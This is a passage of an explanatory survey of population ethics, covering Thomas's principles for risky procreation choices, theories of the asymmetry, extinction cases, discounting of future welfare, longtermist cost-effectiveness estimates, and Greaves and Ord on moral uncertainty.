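- *Statewise Supervenience:* two choices are alike if, however things turn out, the same number of people face each combination. It doesn't matter who they are.
- *Scale Invariance:* two choices are alike if one simply contains several people with identical fates for every person in the other.

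Here is how the principles apply to the couple's choice about Iris:

1. Replace Iris with 100 possible children who would all be at 50 or all be at −50, with the same odds as before. Scale Invariance tells us that this makes no difference.
2. Divide the possibilities into 100 equally likely states, and let a different child be miserable in each. Every child still has a 99 per cent chance of being happy, so by Personwise Supervenience the verdict stays the same.
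3. Each state now contains 99 happy children and one miserable child. Exchange the children's fates so that the miserable one is always Otto. The numbers in each state don't change, so by Statewise Supervenience the verdict doesn't either.

The couple may have Iris if and only if it is permissible to create 99 people who will certainly be at 50 and Otto, who will certainly be at −50. We can also reach this conclusion by calculating expected numbers. Having Iris means an expected 0.99 happy people and 0.01 miserable ones, the same proportions as in the choice without uncertainty.

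This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who thinks the couple may take the gamble but that we mustn't knowingly create a miserable person for the sake of creating happy ones. Pummer thinks it would be too extreme to forbid this in every case. He thinks you may create billions of very happy people along with one who is only just miserable. But he thinks happiness does more to justify suffering when both occur in the same life, and he doubts that any number of marginally happy people could justify creating someone who would suffer for 60 years. On the Expectational Asymmetry and Thomas's principles, 601 people at 0.1 would be enough to justify creating one person at −60.

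All three principles are open to question. Egalitarians may reject Personwise Supervenience, because two people are more unequal if one is lucky when the other is unlucky. Statewise Supervenience conflicts with Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's view that we may take a risk if Ann would live either possible future, but not if Bob would live one of them. Scale Invariance rules out theories on which adding people matters less in a large population. Thomas replies that he is describing only our reasons to do good impartially, and that concerns about equality or fairness may be separate.

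If we accept the principles, the same method works for any choice with a limited number of possible outcomes. Thomas proves that we can then derive all of a theory's verdicts from its verdicts about choices without uncertainty, or from its verdicts about choices that affect only one possible person. The total view becomes the view that we should maximise expected total welfare. In a talk about the paper, Thomas explains that the average view becomes the view that we should maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as expected average welfare. The view that we should minimise harm becomes the view that we should minimise expected harm, which implies that it would be wrong for the couple to have Iris.

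### Four theories of the asymmetry

Thomas then needs a theory that supports the asymmetry when there is no uncertainty. He offers four, because he leaves open whether the theory should be narrow or wide and whether it should be soft or hard. The choice between soft and hard depends on whether new people's happiness can justify making people who would exist anyway worse off.

The narrow theories use three quantities to measure how strong our reason is to choose one option over another. Let *E* be the difference in expected welfare for people who exist either way, *B* the difference due to possible people with bad lives, and *G* the difference due to possible people with good lives. The strength of the reason is

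- narrow and soft: (*E* + *B*) offset by *G*;
- narrow and hard: *E* + (*B* offset by *G*).

"Offset" means *G* can reduce an opposing reason to zero but can't reverse it. Suppose having Iris would cost her parents 2 units of welfare. Then *E* is −2, *B* is −0.5 and *G* is 49.5. On the soft theory, *G* offsets the whole −2.5, so the couple may have Iris. On the hard theory, *G* offsets only the −0.5, which leaves −2, so they ought not to have her.

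Like other wide views, the wide theories pair possible people across the two options. They count anyone left over at the average welfare of the possible people in the larger group. If the alternative to having Iris is having no child, there is nobody to pair her with, so her expected welfare of 49 gives no reason to have her. On the soft version, though, it can offset the burden on her parents.

| | Have Iris at no cost | Have Iris at a cost of 2 to her parents | Have a different child, certain to be at 60, instead of Iris |
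|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | optional | optional | required, strength 0.5 |
| Narrow and hard | optional | wrong | required, strength 0.5 |
| Wide and soft | optional | optional | required, strength 11 |
| Wide and hard | optional | wrong | required, strength 11 |

In the last column, the only reason to prefer the different child on the narrow theories is that she has no risk of misery. If both children had the same 1 per cent chance of being at −50, the couple could choose either on these theories. On the wide theories, the different child's greater happiness is also a reason to prefer her.

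Thomas finds the narrow, soft theory the most natural, though he expects many people to dislike what it implies about non-identity cases. He mentions an example, based on David Boonin's work, in which we create a horse instead of a person who would have much higher welfare. This doesn't seem wrong. But the example supports narrow theories only if it also doesn't seem wrong to create one human being instead of another who would have much higher welfare, and a wide theory could pair only members of the same species.

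The hard theories have a different problem. Suppose we can give Eve either a one-in-three chance of existing with welfare 10 or the certainty of existing with welfare 9. According to Thomas, Roberts thinks both options are permissible in a case like this. But on Thomas's principles, we must treat this choice like one between leaving an existing person at 10 and lowering her to 9 to create two others at 9. A hard theory forbids lowering her welfare, so it also forbids ensuring that Eve exists.

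### Verdicts that go in a circle

The four theories compare two options at a time. With three options, these comparisons can lead in a circle. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam exists whatever we do:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| Second option | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Third option | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On a hard theory, we ought to choose the second option over the first, because Adam gains 5. We ought to choose the third over the second, because Eve and Cain together gain 40 while Adam loses 10. But we ought to choose the first over the third, because Adam gains 5 and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain.

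Elections can produce the same pattern. One majority may prefer Smith to Jones, another Jones to Patel, and a third Patel to Smith. Thomas borrows voting theorist Markus Schulze's beatpath method and replaces the size of each majority with the strength of our reasons for choosing one option over another. In a chain of options, we ought to choose each option over the one before, and the chain is as strong as its weakest link. Option A beats option B if the strongest chain from B to A is stronger than any chain from A to B. An option is permissible if no other option beats it.

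In the example, the reason to move from the second option to the third has strength 30. The only chain back runs through the first option, and each of its steps has strength 5, so the third option beats the second. The chains between the first and third options have strength 5 in both directions, so neither beats the other. We may therefore choose the first option, which leaves Adam at 100, or the third, but not the second.

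The method always leaves at least one permissible option. If one option would beat each of the others in a two-way choice, it is the only permissible one. Minimising complaints doesn't guarantee this.

However, the soft theories still lead to the Parent Trap. If Wilma has Pebbles without the cure rather than staying childless, Wilma gains 2 and Pebbles is at −1, so there is a reason of strength 1 to have Pebbles. If Wilma has Pebbles with the cure rather than without it, Wilma loses 10 and Pebbles gains 11, so there is a reason of strength 1 to take the cure. If Wilma can only stay childless or have Pebbles with the cure, either is permissible, because Pebbles's happiness offsets Wilma's loss. So a chain leads from staying childless to taking the cure, no chain leads back, and Wilma must take the cure. Under the hard theories, she may stay childless.

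Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, proves that a whole class of theories faces a related problem. These theories permit any option that harms nobody, at least when we set aside choices between different possible people, and he includes a later version of Thomas's view among them. His proof uses cases like this one:

| | Ella | A large group of other people |
|---|---|---|
| First option | −9 | never exist |
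| Second option | 1 | 1 each |
| Third option | −10 | 1,000 each |

If only the first and third options are available, the first harms nobody and is therefore permissible. When we add the second option, these theories must accept at least one of four results:

- The first option is permissible, even though everyone in it is miserable and everyone could have had a good life.
- The third option is required, even though it is worse for Ella than the first.
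- The second option is permissible, however many other people lose by it and however much they lose.
- Every option is wrong.

All four of Thomas's 2019 theories require the third option. It contains by far the most welfare, which makes this requirement easier to accept. But if the greater welfare justifies the requirement, we should also have had to choose the third option before the second became available.

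### What the theories imply about extinction

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, points out that few actions would make human extinction close to certain, but many could change its probability. He therefore thinks neutrality about creating happy people is especially hard to apply to extinction. His 2019 paper tests the four theories on a simplified case with three possible futures. The great future has 10²⁰ people with lives well worth living. The drab future has as many people, but some have bad lives and the average life is barely worth living. The extinct future has no future people.

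| | Probably | Small chance | Equally small chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | great | drab | extinct |
| Prevent extinction | great | drab | great |
| Prevent the drab future | great | great | extinct |

Both kinds of prevention place the same burden on people alive now and have the same expected total welfare, which is higher than under the status quo. Preventing the drab future would replace its people with different ones. Thomas assumes that the expected badness of the bad lives in the drab future is greater than the burden of preventing that future. Suppose, for example, that the burden is 1 and the expected badness is 3.

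All four theories require us to prevent the drab future rather than keep the status quo. On the narrow theories, the reason to prevent it has strength 3 − 1 = 2. On the wide theories, this reason is stronger because they also count the greater happiness of the people in the great future.

The case for preventing extinction is weaker. On the hard theories, we ought to keep the status quo, because the extra good lives can't offset the burden on people alive now. On the soft theories, the extra lives can offset that burden, so either choice is permissible.

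When all three options are available, the hard theories therefore require us to prevent the drab future, and the soft theories let us prevent either the drab future or extinction. None of the four theories permits the status quo. Thomas finds this particularly surprising for the narrow, soft theory, because it seems the most permissive. He also thinks it would be hard to change the case so that any of the theories required us to prevent extinction. In his talk, he concludes that many versions of the asymmetry support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

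The verdict against the status quo depends on some lives in the drab future being bad. If everyone in the drab future had a life barely worth living, the narrow theories would permit the status quo, and the narrow, hard theory would require it. Thomas also considers a version of the narrow, hard theory on which the good lives in the drab future can offset the bad ones there. This version requires the status quo even if some of the lives are bad. He tentatively rejects it because it would also let us create one person at welfare level 5 and another at −1 when we could create just one person, also at 5.

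His example deals only with the loss of future people. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would also kill everyone alive at the time. All four theories give full weight to the welfare of people who exist either way, so they could require us to prevent extinction for the sake of people already alive.

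## Discounting the welfare of people in the distant future

In a future as populous as Thomas's, most people would live a very long time from now. Suppose we can clean up a polluted river, and that this would give Yara, who may live beside it in a thousand years, 20 more years of happy life. Marta would gain the same from her operation. There are four reasons we might give the benefit to Yara less weight:

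1. She will live much later than we do.
2. She may never exist, because humanity may die out first.
3. Our act may not affect her, because someone else may clean the river, or pollute it again, before she is born.
4. In a version of the case where she will exist only if we act, her welfare may not count morally.

Economists use the term "pure time preference" for discounting something only because it comes later. It lowers the value of Yara's welfare itself, so a year of her life would count for less than a year of Marta's because of its date, even if we were certain that Yara would exist and that we would help her.

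The other three reasons don't do this. For the second and third, we multiply Yara's 20 years by a probability, just as we would multiply Marta's if her operation might fail. The fourth is doubt about which moral theory is true, and on some theories Yara's years matter as much as anyone's. McMahan's discount on existential benefits does lower the weight of Yara's years, but it applies equally to a child conceived tomorrow.

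Even a low rate of pure time preference has extreme effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one year of life today matters as much as 21,000 years of life a thousand years from now. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) imagine that you can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years. They think you should clearly save the two, but a rate of 1 per cent implies that you should save the one.

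Discounting money is different from discounting welfare. A pound is worth more to us now than in ten years if we expect to be richer by then, because an extra pound matters less to richer people. This reason doesn't apply to pain, which matters just as much if the people who feel it live later.

In the standard economic framework, which Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, we multiply the total welfare at each time, *W*, by a discount factor, Δ, and add up the results:

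*V* = Δ₁*W*₁ + Δ₂*W*₂ + Δ₃*W*₃ + …

Without pure time preference or uncertainty, every welfare discount factor Δ is 1. Greaves points out that this framework takes the population as given. Using the same formula to compare populations of different sizes would commit us to the total view, so choosing a discount rate doesn't settle whether possible people count.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

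The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, rejected pure time preference but still discounted future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity will die out. If that risk is 0.1 per cent every year, the probability that humanity survives for *t* years is 0.999 to the power *t*.

| Years from now | Chance that humanity survives | Expected value of 20 extra years for someone alive then |
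|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 18 years |
| 1,000 | 37% | 7.4 years |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 8 hours |

We can use this discount without assigning a value to never existing. Suppose Yara would live to 80 if we cleaned the river and to 60 if we didn't, and that her chance of existing is 37 per cent either way. If never existing has the value *n*, the expected value for her is 0.37 × 80 + 0.63*n* if we clean the river and 0.37 × 60 + 0.63*n* if we don't. The difference is 7.4 years whatever *n* is. A noncomparativist can reach the same figure by considering only the outcomes in which she exists.

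This works only if our choice doesn't change the risk of extinction. If it does, more people will exist under one option than under the other, and we have to decide whether that is good.

Stern's 0.1 per cent is a small part of his overall discount rate, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives as 1.4 per cent. The rest reflects the expectation that people will grow richer. At 1.4 per cent, £100 of benefits a century from now is worth about £25 today, whereas it would be worth £90 if discounted only for the risk of extinction. The economist William Nordhaus, who favours a higher rate, complained that Stern's results depended on "an extreme assumption about discounting". Supporters of higher rates often appeal to market interest rates, which show how people trade present against future consumption, but people who aren't born yet can't take part in those markets.

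A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year is also a poor guide to the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney notes that when we are unsure of the right discount rate, the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest one we think possible. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. Humanity then has about a 45 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.001 per cent. Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent gives almost the same chance of surviving one century, but makes surviving 10,000 years about 10,000 times less likely.

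### The expected-value case for longtermism

Greaves and colleagues defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity will survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. (This is the chance of surviving the whole period, not a yearly risk.) With ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least

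0.001 × 10 million centuries × 10 billion = 100 trillion.

If the future population is very large, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can save many lives in expectation. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could reduce the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. That would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

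These figures depend heavily on the small chance of a very long future. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and the expected number of future people would be only 100 billion. The asteroid system would then cost $400,000 per life. Greaves and colleagues reply that it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that humanity won't last a billion years.

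The calculation also depends on counting possible people. Almost all the 50 million lives would belong to people who would otherwise never exist, not to people who would otherwise die young. Greaves and colleagues accept that someone with a person-affecting view may not think it bad if these people never exist. But they argue that such a person should still be a longtermist, because we can improve the lives of whoever will exist. A warmer climate could make civilisation permanently poorer, and advanced AI systems with bad values could gain lasting control over human affairs. They calculate that if £1 billion bought a 0.001 percentage point reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe that made the future nearly worthless, a donation of £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best charities that help people now save about four lives for the same money.

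These examples don't depend on the claim that adding happy people is good, but the non-identity problem still applies to them, because such large changes also affect who is born. On a wide person-affecting view, we can still prefer the better-off future. On a narrow view, the case for longtermism must rest mainly on preventing suffering.

### How long our influence lasts

Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a windy putting green, where a golf ball rolls back and forth but stays put if it falls into a hole. Extinction is like the hole, and survival is also fairly stable. Tarsney asks what happens if these states don't last. If we save humanity this century, it may die out later anyway. If we don't, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. After either event, what we did no longer makes any difference.

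If events that would end our influence occur at an average yearly rate *r*, the chance that our influence lasts for *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The rate therefore acts like a discount rate, although it doesn't lower the value of anyone's welfare.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. To estimate the effect of the second option, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least 1 percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

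In his first model, humanity eventually settles other stars. It spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. In his second model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life each year. Unless *r* is extremely small, the expected benefit in the second model is about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ *r*.

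| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Expected years of healthy life, staying on Earth | Expected years of healthy life, settling space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 470 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 12,000 | 4.5 quadrillion |

Reducing extinction risk does more good than public health if *r* is below 0.000135 in the space model, or below 0.000000012 in the Earth model. The second threshold allows only one cancelling event every 83 million years, but Tarsney deliberately used pessimistic figures. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much welfare as today, reducing extinction risk could do more good with *r* as high as 0.006, even if people never settled other stars.

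Tarsney also thinks we should allow for our uncertainty about the models. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity will settle space and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that *r* is no higher than one in a million. The chance of both is only one in a million, but that is enough to make reducing extinction risk about 47 times as valuable as public health. So his calculation supports longtermism, but only for people who are willing to act on minuscule probabilities rather than treat them as zero.

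### How many decisions the argument covers

Some longtermists apply their view to nearly every important decision. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives three reasons to think that the long-run effects of our options seldom outweigh everything else.

The probability of a long-run effect often falls faster than its size grows. If the possible effects of an act follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and the chance of saving trillions is too small to matter. Possible good and bad effects may also cancel out when we know little about either, and we may not be aware of the options that would help the distant future most.

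Thorstad thinks a survey of dangerous asteroids that the US Congress funded in the 1990s may be an exception. The survey cost $70 million and found about 95 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He assumes that an undetected asteroid of this size would have one chance in a million of wiping out humanity, and that the expected number of future people is at least 10 trillion. From this he calculates a cost of $7 per life.

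However, that figure leaves out the chance of an impact, which he puts at one in 6,000 each century. Including it raises the cost to $42,000 per life, about ten times that of the best short-term charities. If the expected future population is 100 trillion, the cost is $4,200, roughly the same as theirs. Even in the example most favourable to longtermism, the result depends on which estimate of the future population we accept.

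### Whether future lives will be good

All these calculations assume that future lives will be good on average. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may have no idea whether this is true. Experts' political forecasts are little better than chance after five years, and climate and population projections rarely extend beyond about a century, yet longtermists make assumptions about average welfare over millions or billions of years. Kruus also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that we can't fully predict a discovery without already having made it.

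We can see what this ignorance does to the case for preventing extinction by supposing that the average life in the long-run future will be at either 50 or −50:

- If the two are equally likely, the expected welfare of a future person is zero, and multiplying it by 100 trillion people still gives zero.
- If the chance of 50 is 51 per cent, expected welfare is 1 instead of 50. The asteroid system then costs $20,000 for each life's worth of welfare at level 50, instead of $400.

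In the second case, a population a thousand times larger would reduce the cost to $20. This fits Kruus's finding that some global health charities do more good than reducing the risk of extinction if we are completely ignorant. If we are only partly ignorant, which does more good depends on how many people we expect.

Complete ignorance about the distant future is hard to establish. We can't predict what people will discover in the next million years, but we know that people generally try to use their discoveries to improve their own lives. This is weak evidence about the distant future, and it doesn't show how people will treat animals or one another, but even weak evidence can move an estimate away from zero.

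### McMahan and Roberts on extinction

If future lives would be good, would it be bad if nobody lived them? McMahan thinks human extinction would be the worst thing that could realistically happen. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) examines McMahan's 2024 explanation of why. McMahan starts from a case by Jonathan Glover in which everyone alive takes a pill that makes them as well off as possible but infertile, raising their welfare from, say, 8 to 10 and making them the last generation.

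McMahan thinks this would make things worse. Since everyone alive benefits, he says, the explanation for why it is worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives. He concludes that possible people matter for their own sakes, that they matter even in outcomes where they never exist, and that existing would have benefited them.

Roberts accepts all three claims but says they don't yet show that extinction is bad. McMahan also needs the claim that missing a benefit counts against an outcome even if the person who misses it never exists in that outcome. Roberts rejects this claim based on Variabilism, which she now calls the loss distinction thesis.

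McMahan argues that if a child's misery is a reason not to create it, another child's happiness should be a reason to create that child. Roberts replies that Variabilism treats the two children differently, and that McMahan can't simply assume it is false. This makes her position consistent, but it gives people who grieve for generations that will never exist little reason to stop grieving.

McMahan poses a harder case for Roberts, in which we could populate a distant planet with a huge number of people. Most would have good lives and a much smaller number would have bad ones, as in Holtug's case of the last people on earth. If only the bad lives count, it seems we mustn't populate the planet. Roberts thinks we may, because each possible person would have a very good chance of a happy life. She compares this to taking a risk that will probably make your own child's life much better.

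Roberts's reply works only if everyone faces the same odds. The gamble isn't good for someone like Otto, who would be miserable if he existed at all. She also accepts that populating the planet is permissible even though the populated planet would be worse than an empty one. Many people will find that as hard to believe as the verdict she wants to avoid.

She raises her own objection to views like McMahan's, which hold that missing out on existence counts for something, but less than an ordinary loss. Suppose you abandon a kitten to a horrible fate and then breed 20 happy ones. She doesn't think this makes up for what you did, and she doubts that 40 would either. But if each new kitten counts for anything, some number must be enough.

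McMahan ends with a dilemma. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. But if our reason to create happy people is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

Large numbers may soften this dilemma. Suppose a new life has only a fiftieth of the weight of an equal benefit to a living person. A couple would then have only a weak reason to have Leo, but 100 trillion new lives would still count for as much as two trillion ordinary ones. That may be too much, and Roberts worries that we might have to make everyone alive far worse off for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever.

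### Uncertainty about whether possible people count

Someone unsure whether McMahan or Roberts is right still has to decide what to do about extinction. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) consider treating this like any other uncertainty, by calculating each option's expected moral value. We multiply the value each theory gives the option by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results.

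The obvious alternative, following the theory we find most likely, may lead us to choose an option that we are 90 per cent sure is much worse. This can happen if we have 10 per cent credence in that theory and less in each of the others.

Greaves and Ord illustrate their approach with a choice about extinction. They assume that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people in each century, or 70 trillion in total. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Measured in whole lives' worth of welfare, the stakes are:

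| | Total view | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to future people | 700 million | 0 |
| Cost to people alive now | −7 million | −7 million |
| Overall | 693 million | −7 million |

The case for the sacrifice on the total view is 99 times as strong as the case against it on presentism. So we should make the sacrifice even if we think presentism is 90 times as likely to be true as the total view. With larger populations, a lower credence in the total view is enough. In a similar calculation about settling 100,000 planets, Greaves and Ord find that a credence of one in 100 million is enough.

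This resembles buying house insurance. You probably won't need it, but a small chance of losing your home matters more than the premium. Similarly, a modest credence that possible people count can outweigh a much higher credence that they don't. We don't know whether a possible person's welfare counts in full or not at all, but it doesn't follow that it is worth only a small fraction of ours.

The method requires us to compare amounts of value across theories. Suppose you have equal credence in the total view and the average view, and must choose between four people at welfare level 50 and 16 people at level 25. Choosing the larger group gains 200 on the total view and loses 25 on the average view, so the larger group seems better. But the average view doesn't determine the size of its units, and if we multiply its values by a million, the smaller group seems better.

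Presentism and the total view both give value to improving a living person's life, so Greaves and Ord suggest setting those values equal, as the table does. Another approach is to give each theory equal influence by making its best and worst options equally far apart. If we apply this only to the two options we face, the theory with the higher credence determines the choice, however many people are at stake.

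Critical levels complicate the result. Someone with 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical level of 65 should act as if she had 50 per cent credence in a critical level of 13. This still favours preventing extinction if future people's welfare will be well above 13. If it will be below 13, the case against their existence grows stronger the more of them there would be.

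Maximizing expected moral value also leads back to a version of the repugnant conclusion. Even with very little credence in the total view, we should prefer a large enough population with welfare just above our combined critical level to any smaller population of very happy people. Greaves and Ord compare this to a mugger who claims to have secret powers and offers you any reward you like for your wallet. However little you trust him, some promised reward would make the exchange worthwhile in expectation. They accept that such cases may be a reason to modify expected value theory when probabilities are extremely low. But they think anyone who knows the arguments in population ethics should have at least about 1 per cent credence in the total view or a critical-level view, so they regard the choice about extinction as more like buying insurance than accepting the mugger's offer.

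The total view overpowers presentism because the stakes for presentists stay the same as the future population grows. The asymmetry about outcomes, on which bad lives make the world worse but good lives don't make it better, raises a further difficulty. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory counts against preventing extinction with a strength that grows without limit, but this asymmetry does if some future lives will be bad.

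Suppose 10 per cent of future people will be as miserable as the other 90 per cent are happy. For every 100 people, there is a gain of 80 lives' worth of welfare on the total view and a loss of 10 on the asymmetry. This eight-to-one ratio holds for any number of people. Someone who thinks the asymmetry is ten times as likely to be true as the total view, and has no credence in any other theory, should therefore refuse to make even a small sacrifice to prevent extinction.
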